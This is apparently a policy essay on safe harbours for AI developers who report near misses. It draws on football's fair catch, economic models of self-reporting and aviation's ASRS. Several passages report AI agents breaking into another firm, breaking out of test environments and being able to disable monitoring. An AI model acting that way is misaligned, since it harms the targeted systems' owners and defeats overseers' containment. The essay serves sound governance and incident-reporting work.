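# Safe harbours for reporting AI near misses, with football's fair catch as a precedent

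## What was the fair catch, and did it reward restraint?

A safe harbour is a rule that spares a party some or all of a penalty if the party meets stated conditions. In safety work, the usual condition is promptly reporting one's own mistake or near miss. American pilots have had such a rule for decades. Whether a similar rule could get AI developers to disclose near misses is a newer and harder question.

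Suppose a van driver reversing across a supermarket's loading yard glances at his phone, looks up and brakes a foot short of a colleague. Nobody else notices. This is a near miss, an event that could have become an incident or caused harm but did not. In AI, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. The equivalent in the yard would be hitting the colleague, or backing into a bay closed to vans, even an empty one. If the supermarket promises that a driver who owns up before the end of his shift will get no written warning, that promise is a safe harbour. If he tells a safety officer who publishes nothing and never reveals who came to her, he has made a confidential report. If the supermarket publishes the story on its website under its own name, that is public disclosure. An AI developer would likewise publish the account under its own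 name.

In nineteenth-century football, roughly speaking, a player who caught a kicked ball cleanly could stop, claim a "fair catch" and take a "free kick" while his opponents stood back. It is about half right to read this rule as a reward for restraint, with the catcher getting safety in exchange for not pressing on. On that reading, the fair catch is an old precedent for rewarding people who stop and speak up.

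### The law of 1863

The Football Association formed in London in October 1863 because schools and clubs played by such different rules that they struggled to play one another. Moriarty-Patten (2013), in *On this weekend in football*, credits much of the work to Ebenezer Cobb Morley, a solicitor who captained the Barnes club and became the Association's first secretary. The members settled thirteen laws that December, including the fair catch as Law 8, and the National Football Museum reproduces them.

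The Football Association's members agreed a definition of the fair catch on 1 December, at a meeting that the newspaper *Bell's Life* reported at length. Play Up Liverpool's *The fourth meeting of the Football Association* reprints the report. The ball had to come off an opponent, whether he kicked it, knocked it on or got in its way. The catcher had to take it before it reached the ground or touched anyone on his own side. A ball kicked behind the goal line did not count.

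After the catch, the player earned a free kick only if he dug his heel into the turf "at once" to claim it. The 1863 laws made no provision for a referee, so he had to make the claim himself. He could then retreat as far as he liked, which gave him room for a run-up and some space to lift the ball over the men in front. His opponents could not advance beyond the heel mark until he had kicked.

A free kick could lead to a goal. Under Law 4, a goal counted if the ball passed between the posts at any height, unless a player threw, knocked or carried it through. Moriarty-Patten quotes a report of a Barnes match against Richmond in which a Mr Gregory caught the ball about 15 yards in front of the Richmond goal, made his mark and scored with a drop kick. The same two clubs played the first match under the new laws on 19 December 1863, with fifteen players a side, and neither scored.

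### What the catcher gave up

Law 9, which follows the fair catch law, matters most in judging whether the fair catch rewarded restraint. It reads, in full, "No player shall carry the ball". A catcher who ignored his right to a free kick could not run with the ball in his hands, and Law 11 stopped him from throwing it to a team-mate. By stopping to take the free kick, he gave up little more than the chance to drop the ball and kick it, or to dribble it away with opponents closing in.

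The opponents also gave up little. Law 10 already barred them from tripping, hacking (kicking an opponent's shins) and using their hands to hold or push anyone. By respecting the mark, they lost the chance to crowd the kicker and perhaps to charge him with a shoulder, which the laws did not mention.

An earlier draft had given a player who made a fair catch a real choice. Draft Law 9 let him run towards the opponents' goal, but Draft Law 10 then let opponents charge, hold, trip or hack him (kick his shins), or wrest the ball from him. If he instead made his mark by digging in his heel, Draft Law 9 barred him from running, but he had the ball to himself.

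The members rejected both draft laws on 1 December. Francis Campbell of Blackheath, the leading defender of hacking, tried to postpone the decision and lost by 13 votes to 4. Morley argued that men with jobs to go to would not play a game that allowed hacking. Campbell thought abolishing it would do away with "all the courage and pluck of the game". The *Bell's Life* report of the three-hour meeting includes no discussion of why a catcher deserved protection. The free kick remained after the Association had removed the run and the worst of the tackling, which had given it a purpose.

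### Rugby School, Harrow and Cambridge

Rugby clubs still used the trade that the Association rejected. Rugby365's *History* traces it to the first written rules of Rugby School, from August 1845, which mention "a kick from a catch". The catcher retreated, his opponents stood on the mark, and they could charge at him once he made to kick. Some boys, William Webb Ellis among them by tradition, preferred to catch the ball and run forward with it. Once running was allowed, the other players needed to know whether the catcher would run or kick. Blackheath's rules of 1862 dealt with this by letting him "either run with the ball or make his mark", again with a heel in the ground. The mark now showed that he had chosen to stop when he could have kept running.

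Harrow School used a spoken call instead. Under the 1858 *Rules of Harrow Football*, a catcher got a free kick if he called "Three yards". If he stayed silent, opponents could knock the ball out of his hands. He wasn't giving up a normal run, because the rules otherwise barred players from touching the ball with their hands. The Victorian sportswriter Montague Shearman, in *The School Games Part 4*, describes a later version in which the call was just "Yards" and the catcher could take up to three running strides before kicking. Near the opponents' goal, he could use those strides to try to jump through it with the ball. If he failed, he still got the free kick from where he had caught the ball, so he could try to score first without losing the kick.

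Cambridge University's footballers had a simpler rule. An early version, quoted on the football history blog Gottfried Fuchs, let a player who caught the ball directly from the foot kick it as best he could "without running with it". The wording includes no call, mark or line for opponents. By the autumn of 1863, a new Cambridge code had banned holding the ball altogether. Sheffield Football Club's rules of 1858 granted a free kick for a fair catch but forbade players to hold the ball in any other case.

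A catcher who stopped gave up something under the Rugby School and Blackheath rules, but almost nothing under those of Harrow, Cambridge, Sheffield or the Association. The rugby codes are therefore the better precedent for restraint.

### Why the Association dropped it

The Association removed the free kick for a fair catch at its annual meeting in February 1866. The best surviving clue to opinion at the time is a letter from William Chesterman, secretary of the Sheffield club, quoted in Playing Pasts' *The Youdan Cup Competition was not played under Sheffield rules*. He wrote that Sheffield had no objection to the proposed changes and was particularly glad that the clause on the fair catch "was to be expunged". Sheffield's own rules had rewarded the fair catch eight years earlier, and Chesterman did not explain why the club was now glad to see the clause removed.

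The most likely explanation is that the members were gradually phasing out handling. According to Nachspielzeiten's *The development of the FA Rules from 1863 to 1882*, they argued over handling in 1866, 1870 and 1871. Players could still legally catch the ball for four years after the fair catch lost its reward. The law of 1870 then forbade handling "under any pretence whatever", and the next year's version made an exception for goalkeepers. This explanation is inferred from the order of events. No one on record complained that players had abused the fair catch or that it rewarded them for the wrong thing.

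Nachspielzeiten also records that from 1872 the Association used the free kick to punish a team that had broken a law. A kick that players had once earned and claimed for themselves became compensation for the other team's offence, which is how most people know it today.

### Where it survived

Rugby kept the fair catch and called it the mark. For about a century the catcher had to stand still with his heel in the ground and his toe raised, and shout "Mark" as he took the ball. He could claim a mark anywhere on the field and kick for goal from it. In the 1970s the rugby union authorities confined the mark to within 22 metres of the catcher's own goal line and stopped him from scoring directly from it. Rugby365 dates the new boundary to 1971; other accounts put the whole change in 1977. The mark is now a way for a defender to escape pressure, and the 2018 law describes it as "a means of stopping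 play within a player's own 22".

The fair catch became a bigger part of the game in Australia. The rules that the Melbourne Football Club wrote in May 1859 let a player who caught the ball directly from the foot call "mark" and take a free kick, with no opponent allowed inside the marked spot. The catch also gave him valuable protection, because the same rules otherwise let opponents trip and push a player who had the ball. He did not give up a chance to run by calling a mark, since the 1860 *Melbourne Rules of Football* forbade running with the ball "in any case". Australian footballers can now mark the ball anywhere on the ground, from any kick that travels at least 15 metres, and they take many of their shots at goal from marks.

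American colleges took the fair catch from rugby. Under the 1876 code of the Intercollegiate Football Association, a player who had made and claimed a fair catch had to punt the ball downfield, drop-kick it or place-kick it. This was an attractive reward because the catcher would have wanted to kick anyway. Football Archaeology's *Today's Tidbit... 1876 IFA Rule #43* explains that teams of the time gained ground mainly by kicking, and that the rules did not yet let a team keep the ball and start a fresh play from the spot.

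The size of the protection also mattered. Until 1896, opponents could stand on the mark, so the kicker had to drop back seven or eight yards to get the ball over them. After 1896, they had to stand at least ten yards away. Football Archaeology's *Today's Tidbit... 1876 IFA Rule #44* reports that the change encouraged more attempts at goal after fair catches. It gives no counts, so this is only a historian's judgement, but it is the one case in the fair catch's history where the terms improved and more players seem to have accepted them.

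### Restraint, skill or safety?

None of the rule books gives a reason for the fair catch, but Shearman gives one for Harrow. He thought "free catching" had come in because boys found it hard to score with a heavy ball under a strict offside rule. This is a guess about events well before his own time (he writes "no doubt"), but it comes from a near-contemporary. He does not mention rewarding a boy for holding back.

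Safety has better indirect support as the purpose. The Melbourne rules allowed tripping and pushing, but not against the catcher. In American football, a player waiting under a high kick is looking up while tacklers run at him, and Football Archaeology treats the modern fair catch as a safety measure for him. Canadian football has no fair catch, but it protects the catcher by keeping tacklers five yards away until he has the ball, and he can then run with it. Rewarding skill is a natural guess at the purpose in Australia, where players prize a high catch, but again none of the early texts states it.

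Nothing in the sources from the period suggests that the people who wrote the rules meant to reward restraint, but some codes did reward it. Where the catcher could run, the law rewarded him for stopping. That may be enough for a comparison with safe harbours, because a company need not be modest or public-spirited to report a near miss, as long as it finds the terms better than silence.

### Why players so rarely take the kick

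Goals from a mark were always rare in rugby. A player had to catch an opponent's kick within range of that opponent's goal, which usually meant the other side had blundered. The defenders could then advance to the mark, which forced him to kick from farther back. They could also charge as soon as he began his run-up or placed the ball on the ground, so his protection ended before he kicked.

The scoring also favoured open play over the mark. According to Rugby365, from 1905 a goal dropped in open play was worth four points, while a goal from a mark stayed at three. In 1928 New Zealand beat South Africa 7–6 in Johannesburg. Each side kicked a penalty goal and a dropped goal, but South Africa's Phil Mostert dropped his from a mark and New Zealand's Archie Strang dropped his in open play. If Mostert had scored his in open play, South Africa would have tied the match, though he might never have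 got the kick away with New Zealanders on top of him.

American football is the clearer case. Players often make fair catches, signalling with a raised arm while the ball is in the air. The catcher gives up his chance to run the ball back, and his team starts its next play from the spot of the catch. It may instead take an unopposed kick at goal worth three points. In theory, this kick is better than an ordinary field goal because the kicker can take a proper run-up, no team-mate has to snap the ball to him, and the defenders must stand ten yards off, so he can hit it low and long.

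Teams almost never attempt the free kick that a fair catch allows. Researchers have found 34 attempts in regular-season and playoff games in National Football League (NFL) history, ten of them successful. Most fair catches happen too far from the goal, and a team that has just gained possession can usually do better by keeping the ball and trying for a touchdown, worth six points. Every known attempt after 1933 came in the last 30 seconds of a half, when there was no time left for anything else. Bill Belichick of New England turned down a 75-yard attempt even at the end of normal time in the 2017 Super Bowl, with the scores level, because Atlanta could have caught a short kick and run it back for a touchdown.

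The NFL's latest successful fair catch kick came on 19 December 2024, when Cameron Dicker of the Los Angeles Chargers scored from 57 yards against Denver, the longest on record. A penalty for interfering with the catcher had moved the ball 15 yards closer. Dicker's kick was the league's first success since 1976, and nine kickers had tried and missed in between. College football had gone without the kick since 1950 and restored it for the 2026 season. The most recent recorded college success came on 31 October 2026, when Kaleb Wayt of Johns Hopkins University scored from 39 yards against Muhlenberg. On 22 November, Will Reichard of Minnesota tried from 71 yards in the NFL and missed.

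In American football, catchers constantly accept the protection of a fair catch because a tackler is about to hit them and their team keeps the ball, but teams rarely take the kick it also allows because they nearly always have a better option. Even a generous reward can go unclaimed when the alternative is worth more.

### The bargain, and where the comparison breaks

The fair catch, as Blackheath wrote it down in 1862, is a bargain with four parts. Each part has a rough counterpart in a safe harbour for AI near misses.

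- The catcher gives up the run. A developer that reports gives up the option of saying nothing and carrying on as before.
- The opponents give up the tackle. Regulators, and perhaps people who might sue, give up some of the penalty they could otherwise seek.
- The claim is immediate. A catcher cannot run ten yards, see a tackler coming and then put his heel down, and a developer should not be able to wait until a journalist calls.
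- The protection is limited. It covers one kick from behind one mark, and it does not excuse a foul a minute later. A safe harbour would likewise cover the event in the report and leave other conduct open to punishment.

A fair catch differs from a near-miss report mainly in who can see what happened. Everyone on the field can see the catch, and by claiming it the catcher tells opponents only what he means to do next. A near miss at an AI company may leave no trace outside the company's own records, so the developer's report would reveal what others don't know. A Harrow boy who forgot to call "Yards" could lose the ball within a second, but a developer may lose nothing by staying silent about a near miss, and outsiders have no simple way to count the ones that go unreported.

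The two rules also reward different things. The catcher asks for a prize for having just done something well, while a developer reporting a near miss asks for leniency after something nearly went wrong, often through its own fault.

Football's nearest equivalent to that kind of admission is a different rule in the Harrow game. Under Harrow School's *Rules Of Harrow football*, a player who accidentally breaks a rule, for instance by playing offside, must "stand away at once", and he gets nothing for doing so. The rules rely on players' consciences, and Shearman noted that umpires could send a rule-breaker off the field but very seldom had to. Most of the boys he was describing had to play at least twice a week, against schoolmates who could often see the offence for themselves.

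## Why would an AI developer keep a near miss to itself?

An AI developer can often choose whether anyone else hears of its near miss, whereas a Harrow boy who played offside did so in front of his schoolmates.

In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a practice network that should be cut off from the internet. On Monday an engineer discovers that the network was connected all weekend. The agent never happened to try an outside address, so it harmed nobody and crossed no limit. The engineer closes the connection in ten minutes, and her employer must then decide whether to tell a regulator, other developers or the public.

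### What a report costs, and who gains from it

A developer that reports a near miss could be fined, but a near miss like this one may not break any law, and the company's lawyers may worry more about lawsuits. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to establish. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's agents broke into another firm. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta pointed to OpenAI's own disclosure that agents could disable its monitoring.

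Fear of liability can shape what a company writes down. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers and policyholders in cyber insurance sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury what investigators find so that it can't be used as evidence of negligence.

Disclosing a near miss can also drive away customers and help rivals. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers may pick the one with no published near misses, even if that supplier looked less hard. A useful account of the open link would also describe how the developer builds its tests, which competitors would like to know. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, has an interest in stressing these drawbacks, but its members would also be the ones to face them. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI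 Risks* (2026) warns that the value of sharing information "erodes quickly" if firms fear penalties, liability or a competitive disadvantage. It adds that firms will share less if telling other firms about a problem triggers a legal duty to report it.

Disclosing a near miss can have consequences beyond formal penalties. After Anthropic disclosed incidents in July 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, wrote to ask whether anyone had noticed odd network traffic earlier, whether the company had collected logs and who was responsible for reading them. It also asked whether Anthropic would hold back training runs until an outside review had finished. In June the US government had gone further and restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company switched them off for all users. OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security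 Concerns* (2026) classes that episode as a hazard rather than an incident, because nobody had reported any actual harm. A developer with a near miss to report might reasonably fear similar treatment, and losing its best product for a few weeks could cost it more than most fines.

Reporting a near miss mostly benefits others. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for such reports, including preventing repeats, spotting new risks, testing safeguards and pricing insurance. Few of these earn the reporting company money. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* recounts that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents. Anthropic had learned where to look from a disclosure whose downsides fell on OpenAI.

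Reporting also benefits the company, which may earn a reputation for candour and hear from other developers about problems it hasn't met yet. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share some safety information with one another, and the Forum credits the arrangement with concrete improvements, though it doesn't describe any. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose sharing reports only with developers that contribute their own. Commercially sensitive details would go to the government alone, which would also reduce the commercial risk of taking part.

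### A rule for when to report

A simple rule captures the choice. A developer reports when

R − b < q × H

R is the developer's cost from reporting the near miss, and b is its benefit. The chance that the event comes out anyway is q, and H is the developer's cost if it comes out after being hidden. The net cost of reporting is therefore R − b, and the expected cost of silence is qH.

The figures below are invented and could be millions of dollars. The developer starts with R = 40, b = 0, q = 10% and H = 200. "Protection" means anything that reduces the cost of reporting by a fixed amount.

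| Invented case | Net cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40 | 10% of 200 = 20 | Silence |
| Protection worth 10 | 30 | 20 | Silence |
| Protection worth 25 | 15 | 20 | Report |
| No protection, but q rises to 25% | 40 | 25% of 200 = 50 | Report |

Protection worth 10 doesn't change this developer's decision. In an industry where costs differ between firms, it might lead a few others to report, but a legislature could easily pass a modest safe harbour and see almost no reports. The last row shows that a developer with no protection will report if it thinks the story is likely enough to get out.

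For a near miss, q is probably low. Nobody was hurt, so nobody has a reason to complain or sue, and a leak would most likely come from an employee. Even a real intrusion can go unnoticed. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that security systems at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into, picked up a signal of the attack but did not escalate it.

H can be large because hiding something is often treated as a second offence. Under hit-and-run laws, a driver who leaves the scene without reporting the accident commits a crime, whoever caused it. Bonta's complaint similarly accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public and of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Florida's earlier suit alleges that the company concealed risks and suppressed internal warnings (Florida Attorney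 General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). No court has yet decided these allegations, but a company lawyer estimating H would take them seriously.

The rule is crude because it treats a company as one calculating person, when the engineer who found the open link may never tell her manager, and because nobody knows the true figures. It is still good enough to show which changes would matter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reaches a compatible view by a different route. It suggests that reporting systems may work better where those who report share an interest in the results, or where safe harbours or other incentives support reporting.

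### How big a discount?

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) argue that people who turn themselves in should pay the penalty they would have paid, on average, if they had kept quiet.

In another invented example, an inspector checks one firm in ten, and the fine for breaking a rule is 200. A firm that breaks the rule and says nothing therefore expects to pay 20 on average, so it will break the rule only if it gains at least that much. Now the inspector offers a fine of 20 to any firm that confesses. The expected fine is still 20, so the same firms are deterred as before, but the inspector no longer needs to check those that have confessed. If 300 out of 1,000 firms break the rule and all of them confess, she checks a tenth of the other 700, which means 70 inspections instead of 100. The guilty firms may also prefer a certain fine of 20 to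 a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 200.

In Kaplow and Shavell's notation, p is the chance of detection, s is the full penalty and r is the penalty after a confession. They set r = ps, so the expected penalty is the same whether or not a person confesses, and they assume that people then tell the truth. In practice, the inspector could set r slightly below ps to make sure.

Full amnesty is therefore unnecessary, and in this model it is harmful. If confessing wiped out the fine, firms that stood to gain only 5 or 10 would also start breaking the rule, because they could confess and pay nothing.

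The right discount can still be very large. It equals the full penalty multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, so it is 90% when the inspector would catch one offender in ten, and 98% when she would catch one in fifty. For near misses that almost never come to light, the discount may be hard to tell from amnesty. It should also shrink as evidence builds up. Kaplow and Shavell would give a large reduction to someone who confesses before the police have much evidence, and a small one to someone who waits until they have a strong case.

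The economist Robert Innes later gave two more reasons to encourage confessions, in articles of 1999 and 2001. People who report early can start cleaning up the damage straight away, and they have no reason to spend money on avoiding detection. Both points apply well to AI, since a developer that reports the open link can help others close theirs and doesn't need to keep its engineers quiet.

### Where the theory fits AI badly

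Kaplow and Shavell assume that one authority sets the penalties for confessing and for being caught. But AI developers face state attorneys general, federal agencies, foreign regulators, private plaintiffs and their own customers. Suppose reporting costs our developer 40, of which only 10 is a regulator's fine and the rest comes from lawsuits and lost business. Even if the regulator waives the entire fine, reporting still costs 30 and the developer will keep quiet, as in the second row of the table.

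They also assume that there is a penalty to reduce. Their model covers acts that cause harm only some of the time, but the person reports the harm after it has happened. In a near miss, no harm has happened yet. If leaving the link open broke no law, the regulator has no penalty to waive, and the developer is afraid of how everyone other than the regulator will react.

In the basic model, an inspection always reveals the truth. Kaplow and Shavell relax this assumption and find that when inspectors make mistakes, self-reporting becomes more valuable compared with enforcement without it. But inspection still depends on records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting at Anthropic that switched off both the safety filters and the logging of the affected traffic, so finding the problem later required going back to the raw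 transcripts. Where an inspector would find nothing, the expected penalty for silence is close to zero, so a developer would accept almost no penalty for confessing.

Reports also cost money to process. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of illegal left turns. If every driver reported their own, the paperwork would cost a lot compared with the harm, and the police would need almost as many officers on the road as before. A rule that made developers report every misconfigured test could similarly make the useful reports hard to find.

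In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a confession is useful because it saves an inspection and reduces the risk people bear. With AI near misses, the main value is what other developers learn from the report. That could justify a larger reduction in the penalty than their model does, though it would weaken deterrence somewhat. How much larger depends on how often a near miss at one developer is followed by a similar incident at another, and nobody has good figures for that.

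### How much care to take beforehand

The reporting rule applies after a near miss has happened, but the protection it offers can also affect how much a developer spends beforehand on preventing one.

In the table's first row, the developer stays silent and each near miss costs it 20 on average, so an automatic check that costs 18 and prevents one near miss is worth buying. With protection worth 25, the developer reports and each near miss costs it only 15, so the check is no longer worth buying. With protection worth 20, which is Kaplow and Shavell's discount, a near miss still costs 20 and the check is still worth buying. Raising q to 25% works better than either level of protection, because the developer reports and each near miss costs it the full 40, giving it twice as much reason to be careful as when a near miss costs 20.

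This is the best argument for trying to make discovery more likely before offering protection, if anyone can do so cheaply. But the argument probably overstates the danger of protection. A developer has other reasons to prevent near misses, chiefly that the next one might become an incident. A careless company could also lose its protection if the safe harbour excluded repeated or reckless conduct.

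### How hard to look

The developer also decides how hard to look for near misses. Kaplow and Shavell mostly assume that people know what they have done, although they mention a firm that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is regulated. AI developers are often unaware of near misses too, because their agents produce far more text than any person could read.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how much the effort of looking for incidents can vary. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the results of the company's first review. Anthropic later disclosed that this review, which scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used its AI model Claude to read the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged, and found no others as serious. A developer that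 stopped after the first scan could honestly have said that it knew of only three incidents.

An internal investigation can also expose a company to fines, as the Coors Brewing Company found in Colorado in the 1990s. During a costly review of its brewery, Coors discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. It told the state, which sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that regulators would never otherwise have known about. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) use the case to introduce a general problem. When a company investigates itself, the documents it creates and the employees who learn of the violations make it easier to catch.

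They suppose, for illustration, that a regulator has a 30% chance of finding a problem if the company has investigated and 15% if it hasn't. If we add an invented harm of 100, the regulator has to set the fine at about 333 to make a company that has investigated face the full cost of the harm, because 30% of 333 is 100. But a company that never investigated then expects to pay only 50.

Now suppose the problem would cost 80 to fix. Society would gain 20 from the repair, less the cost of looking. The company would rather stay ignorant, because its expected fine of 50 is less than the 80 it would spend on the repair. If the repair would cost 150, it isn't worth doing, and looking only doubles the company's expected fine from 50 to 100. In both cases the company looks too little.

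The same thing can happen under a safe harbour. Suppose a developer that never checks its logs has a 5% chance of being found out, and would then lose 100 rather than 200 because it hid nothing. On average, it loses 5 by not looking. If it looks, finds the near miss and reports it with protection worth 25, it loses 15 plus the cost of the search. These figures are also invented, but they show how protection that is enough to make a developer report a near miss it knows about may be too little to make it look for one.

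Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic remedy is to fine companies more heavily if they haven't investigated. In the example, the fine would be about 667 for a company that hadn't investigated and 333 for one that had, so both would expect to pay 100. Pfaff and Sanchirico attribute to a 1996 article by Dana the objection that immunity for companies that audit themselves would weaken their reasons to prevent violations. The remedy answers this objection because it gives no company immunity.

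The trouble is that a regulator usually can't tell who has looked. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest three kinds of evidence it could use instead:

- **How it found the problem.** In their example, 70% of the investigating companies that the regulator catches are caught with the help of a revealing document, against 20% of the others. A fine of one and a third times the harm where there is a document, and eight times the harm where there isn't, makes both kinds of company expect to pay exactly the harm. (The article prints the lower fine as "one-third", but its own equations balance only at one and a third.)
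- **Whether the company disclosed it.** Only a company that has looked can give a verifiable account of what it found, so a discount for disclosure also rewards looking.
- **Whether the company would have fixed it.** The regulator adds a penalty for harms that would have been worth fixing if the company had known about them. Pfaff and Sanchirico call this "inverse negligence". Under ordinary negligence a careful company pays nothing and a careless one pays for the harm. Here even a careful company pays for any harm it leaves unfixed, and one that never looked can pay extra.

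The discount for disclosure is closest to a safe harbour, but Pfaff and Sanchirico are wary of it. A company might report its milder problems so that the regulator leaves it alone while it hides the worst, or invent a moderate one to distract from something it only suspects. The regulator also has to stay ready to inspect, or the threat behind the discount weakens. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000) likewise finds that self-policing reduces the cost of inspections but can't eliminate it.

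Setting penalties by how a problem came to light would reverse a lawyer's usual advice, because a developer exposed by its own incident log would pay less than one the regulator caught with no log. That suits AI quite well, since everyone would need logs to learn from a near miss. However, the regulator would have to know roughly how much more often it catches developers that look for problems than those that don't, and with so few cases on record it could only guess.

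## Has protecting people who report worked in aviation?

American aviation has far more cases to learn from than AI does. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have sent more than 2.3 million confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes and enforces the rules of flying, pays for the system, and NASA receives the reports and keeps them confidential.

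The system has clearly succeeded in getting people to report. It is much harder to say how many accidents it has prevented, and a 2025 collision near Washington showed that warnings can accumulate without anyone acting on them.

### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 was heading for Dulles airport, outside Washington, through cloud and strong winds. It was 44 nautical miles out when a controller cleared it for its approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean he could descend straight to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only much closer to the airport. He noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on his chart, discussed it with his crew and kept descending. The plane hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

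In *CFIT, Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, N54328, Berryville, Virginia* (1974), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, blamed the crash on the crew's decision to descend, which it attributed to unclear air traffic procedures.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and missed the mountain. United had recently begun letting its pilots report safety problems anonymously, with a promise not to punish them, and this crew used the program to report its mistake. United sent a notice to its own pilots and contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles, but it saw no need to recommend that the FAA change anything. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) explains that there was no accepted way to get such a warning to the rest of the industry.

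Better reporting would have fixed only part of what went wrong. People usually tell this as a story about a lesson that never reached TWA, which is fair, but the US Air Force and TWA itself had also told the FAA that pilots could misread the words "cleared for the approach". The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to resolve the confusion, after knowing about it for several years, as a contributing cause.

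### Why the FAA's own scheme failed

Witnesses told the NTSB's investigators that people kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. They wanted a reporting system with immunity, and the FAA started one in the spring of 1975.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) offered generous protection. A report sent within five days of an event protected everyone involved from disciplinary action, not just the person who sent it. The exceptions were accidents, crimes, reckless flying, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. But the reports went to the FAA itself, which would keep names secret only on request and as far as the law allowed.

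Most aviation organisations opposed the scheme. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces this to distrust of the FAA. Many people in aviation believed the agency had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near collisions. It had also offered immunity to people who reported near collisions, then withdrawn it. Reports then fell so far that the FAA stopped collecting them.

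The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its researchers were already studying human error in flying. NASA began taking reports in April 1976 and received 1,464 in the first quarter, according to Billings, a NASA scientist. Eisenbraun estimates that reporting increased about tenfold over the FAA's scheme.

Both agencies offered almost the same immunity, so the switch is a rough test of what a trusted custodian adds. The test is rough because the main pilots' and controllers' organisations also agreed to recommend the new system to their members, though they might well have refused if the reports had still gone to the FAA.

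### From a pilot's mistake to a published lesson

Suppose an airline pilot mishears an instruction and climbs to 11,000 feet instead of 10,000. No other aircraft is nearby, but a controller sees the error on radar. Under the current terms, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the pilot has ten days to send NASA a report, counted from the violation or from when he knew or should have known about it.

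The form has a strip with his name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and group reports of the same event. If the pilot describes a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart, the analysts can send an alert, without his name, to whoever can fix it. An analyst may also phone him for more detail.

NASA then de-identifies the report by removing whatever shows who sent it. It returns the strip to the pilot with a date stamp, keeps no copy and eventually destroys the original report. The de-identified account may go into a public database or appear in NASA's monthly newsletter. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, said that about 7% of reports reach the database.

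Meanwhile, the FAA may pursue the pilot using the controller's evidence. It can't ask NASA for his report or use the report against him, but it can still find that he broke a rule. If it does, he shows it the stamped strip, and the FAA waives any fine or suspension of his licence. The finding stands, and he can't get another waiver for a violation in the next five years.

The pilot doesn't have to report before the FAA finds out. He can file on the ninth day, after hearing that the controller has complained about him. That is looser than the fair catch, which a player had to claim at once.

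The waiver has limits. NASA passes reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the names still attached. The FAA can also act against a pilot whose conduct shows that he isn't competent or qualified to fly.

Deliberate violations don't qualify either. In a case published by Justia, a federal appeals court upheld the suspension of a pilot named Booher, who had filed a report but had broken the rule on purpose. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a less clear case, in which the NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, refused a waiver to someone whose conduct was neither deliberate nor "inadvertent".

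### The argument over immunity in 1979

NASA's system at first kept the FAA's original waiver, so one report protected everyone involved. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the waiver and relying on confidentiality alone.

According to Eisenbraun, Bond said that the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. On those figures, the waiver blocked about a quarter of the FAA's cases. Bond also complained that at least one airline was giving its pilots blank forms and telling them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

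John Burton, the congressman who chaired the committee overseeing the FAA, replied that the FAA was partly to blame. It had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported an event, and it had missed that deadline in about 28% of the blocked cases. Pilots and controllers argued that people would stop reporting without the waiver.

Under the resulting compromise, each person now had to file a separate report to get protection, the FAA could record a violation even when it waived the penalty, and a previous violation ruled out a waiver. In return, the deadline for filing went from five days to ten, and the FAA wrote into its regulations that it would not use the reports for discipline.

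Reporting didn't collapse after this, which suggests that protection much narrower than full amnesty can be enough to keep people reporting. That fits Kaplow and Shavell's view that a confession should reduce the penalty rather than remove it.

### Why pilots file

A pilot has little to lose by reporting, because the FAA never sees the report, and he may have something to gain. Suppose a suspension would cost him $20,000 and there is a 5% chance that the FAA will seek one. A report that takes him half an hour then saves him $1,000 on average. If the chance were one in a thousand, it would save him only $20.

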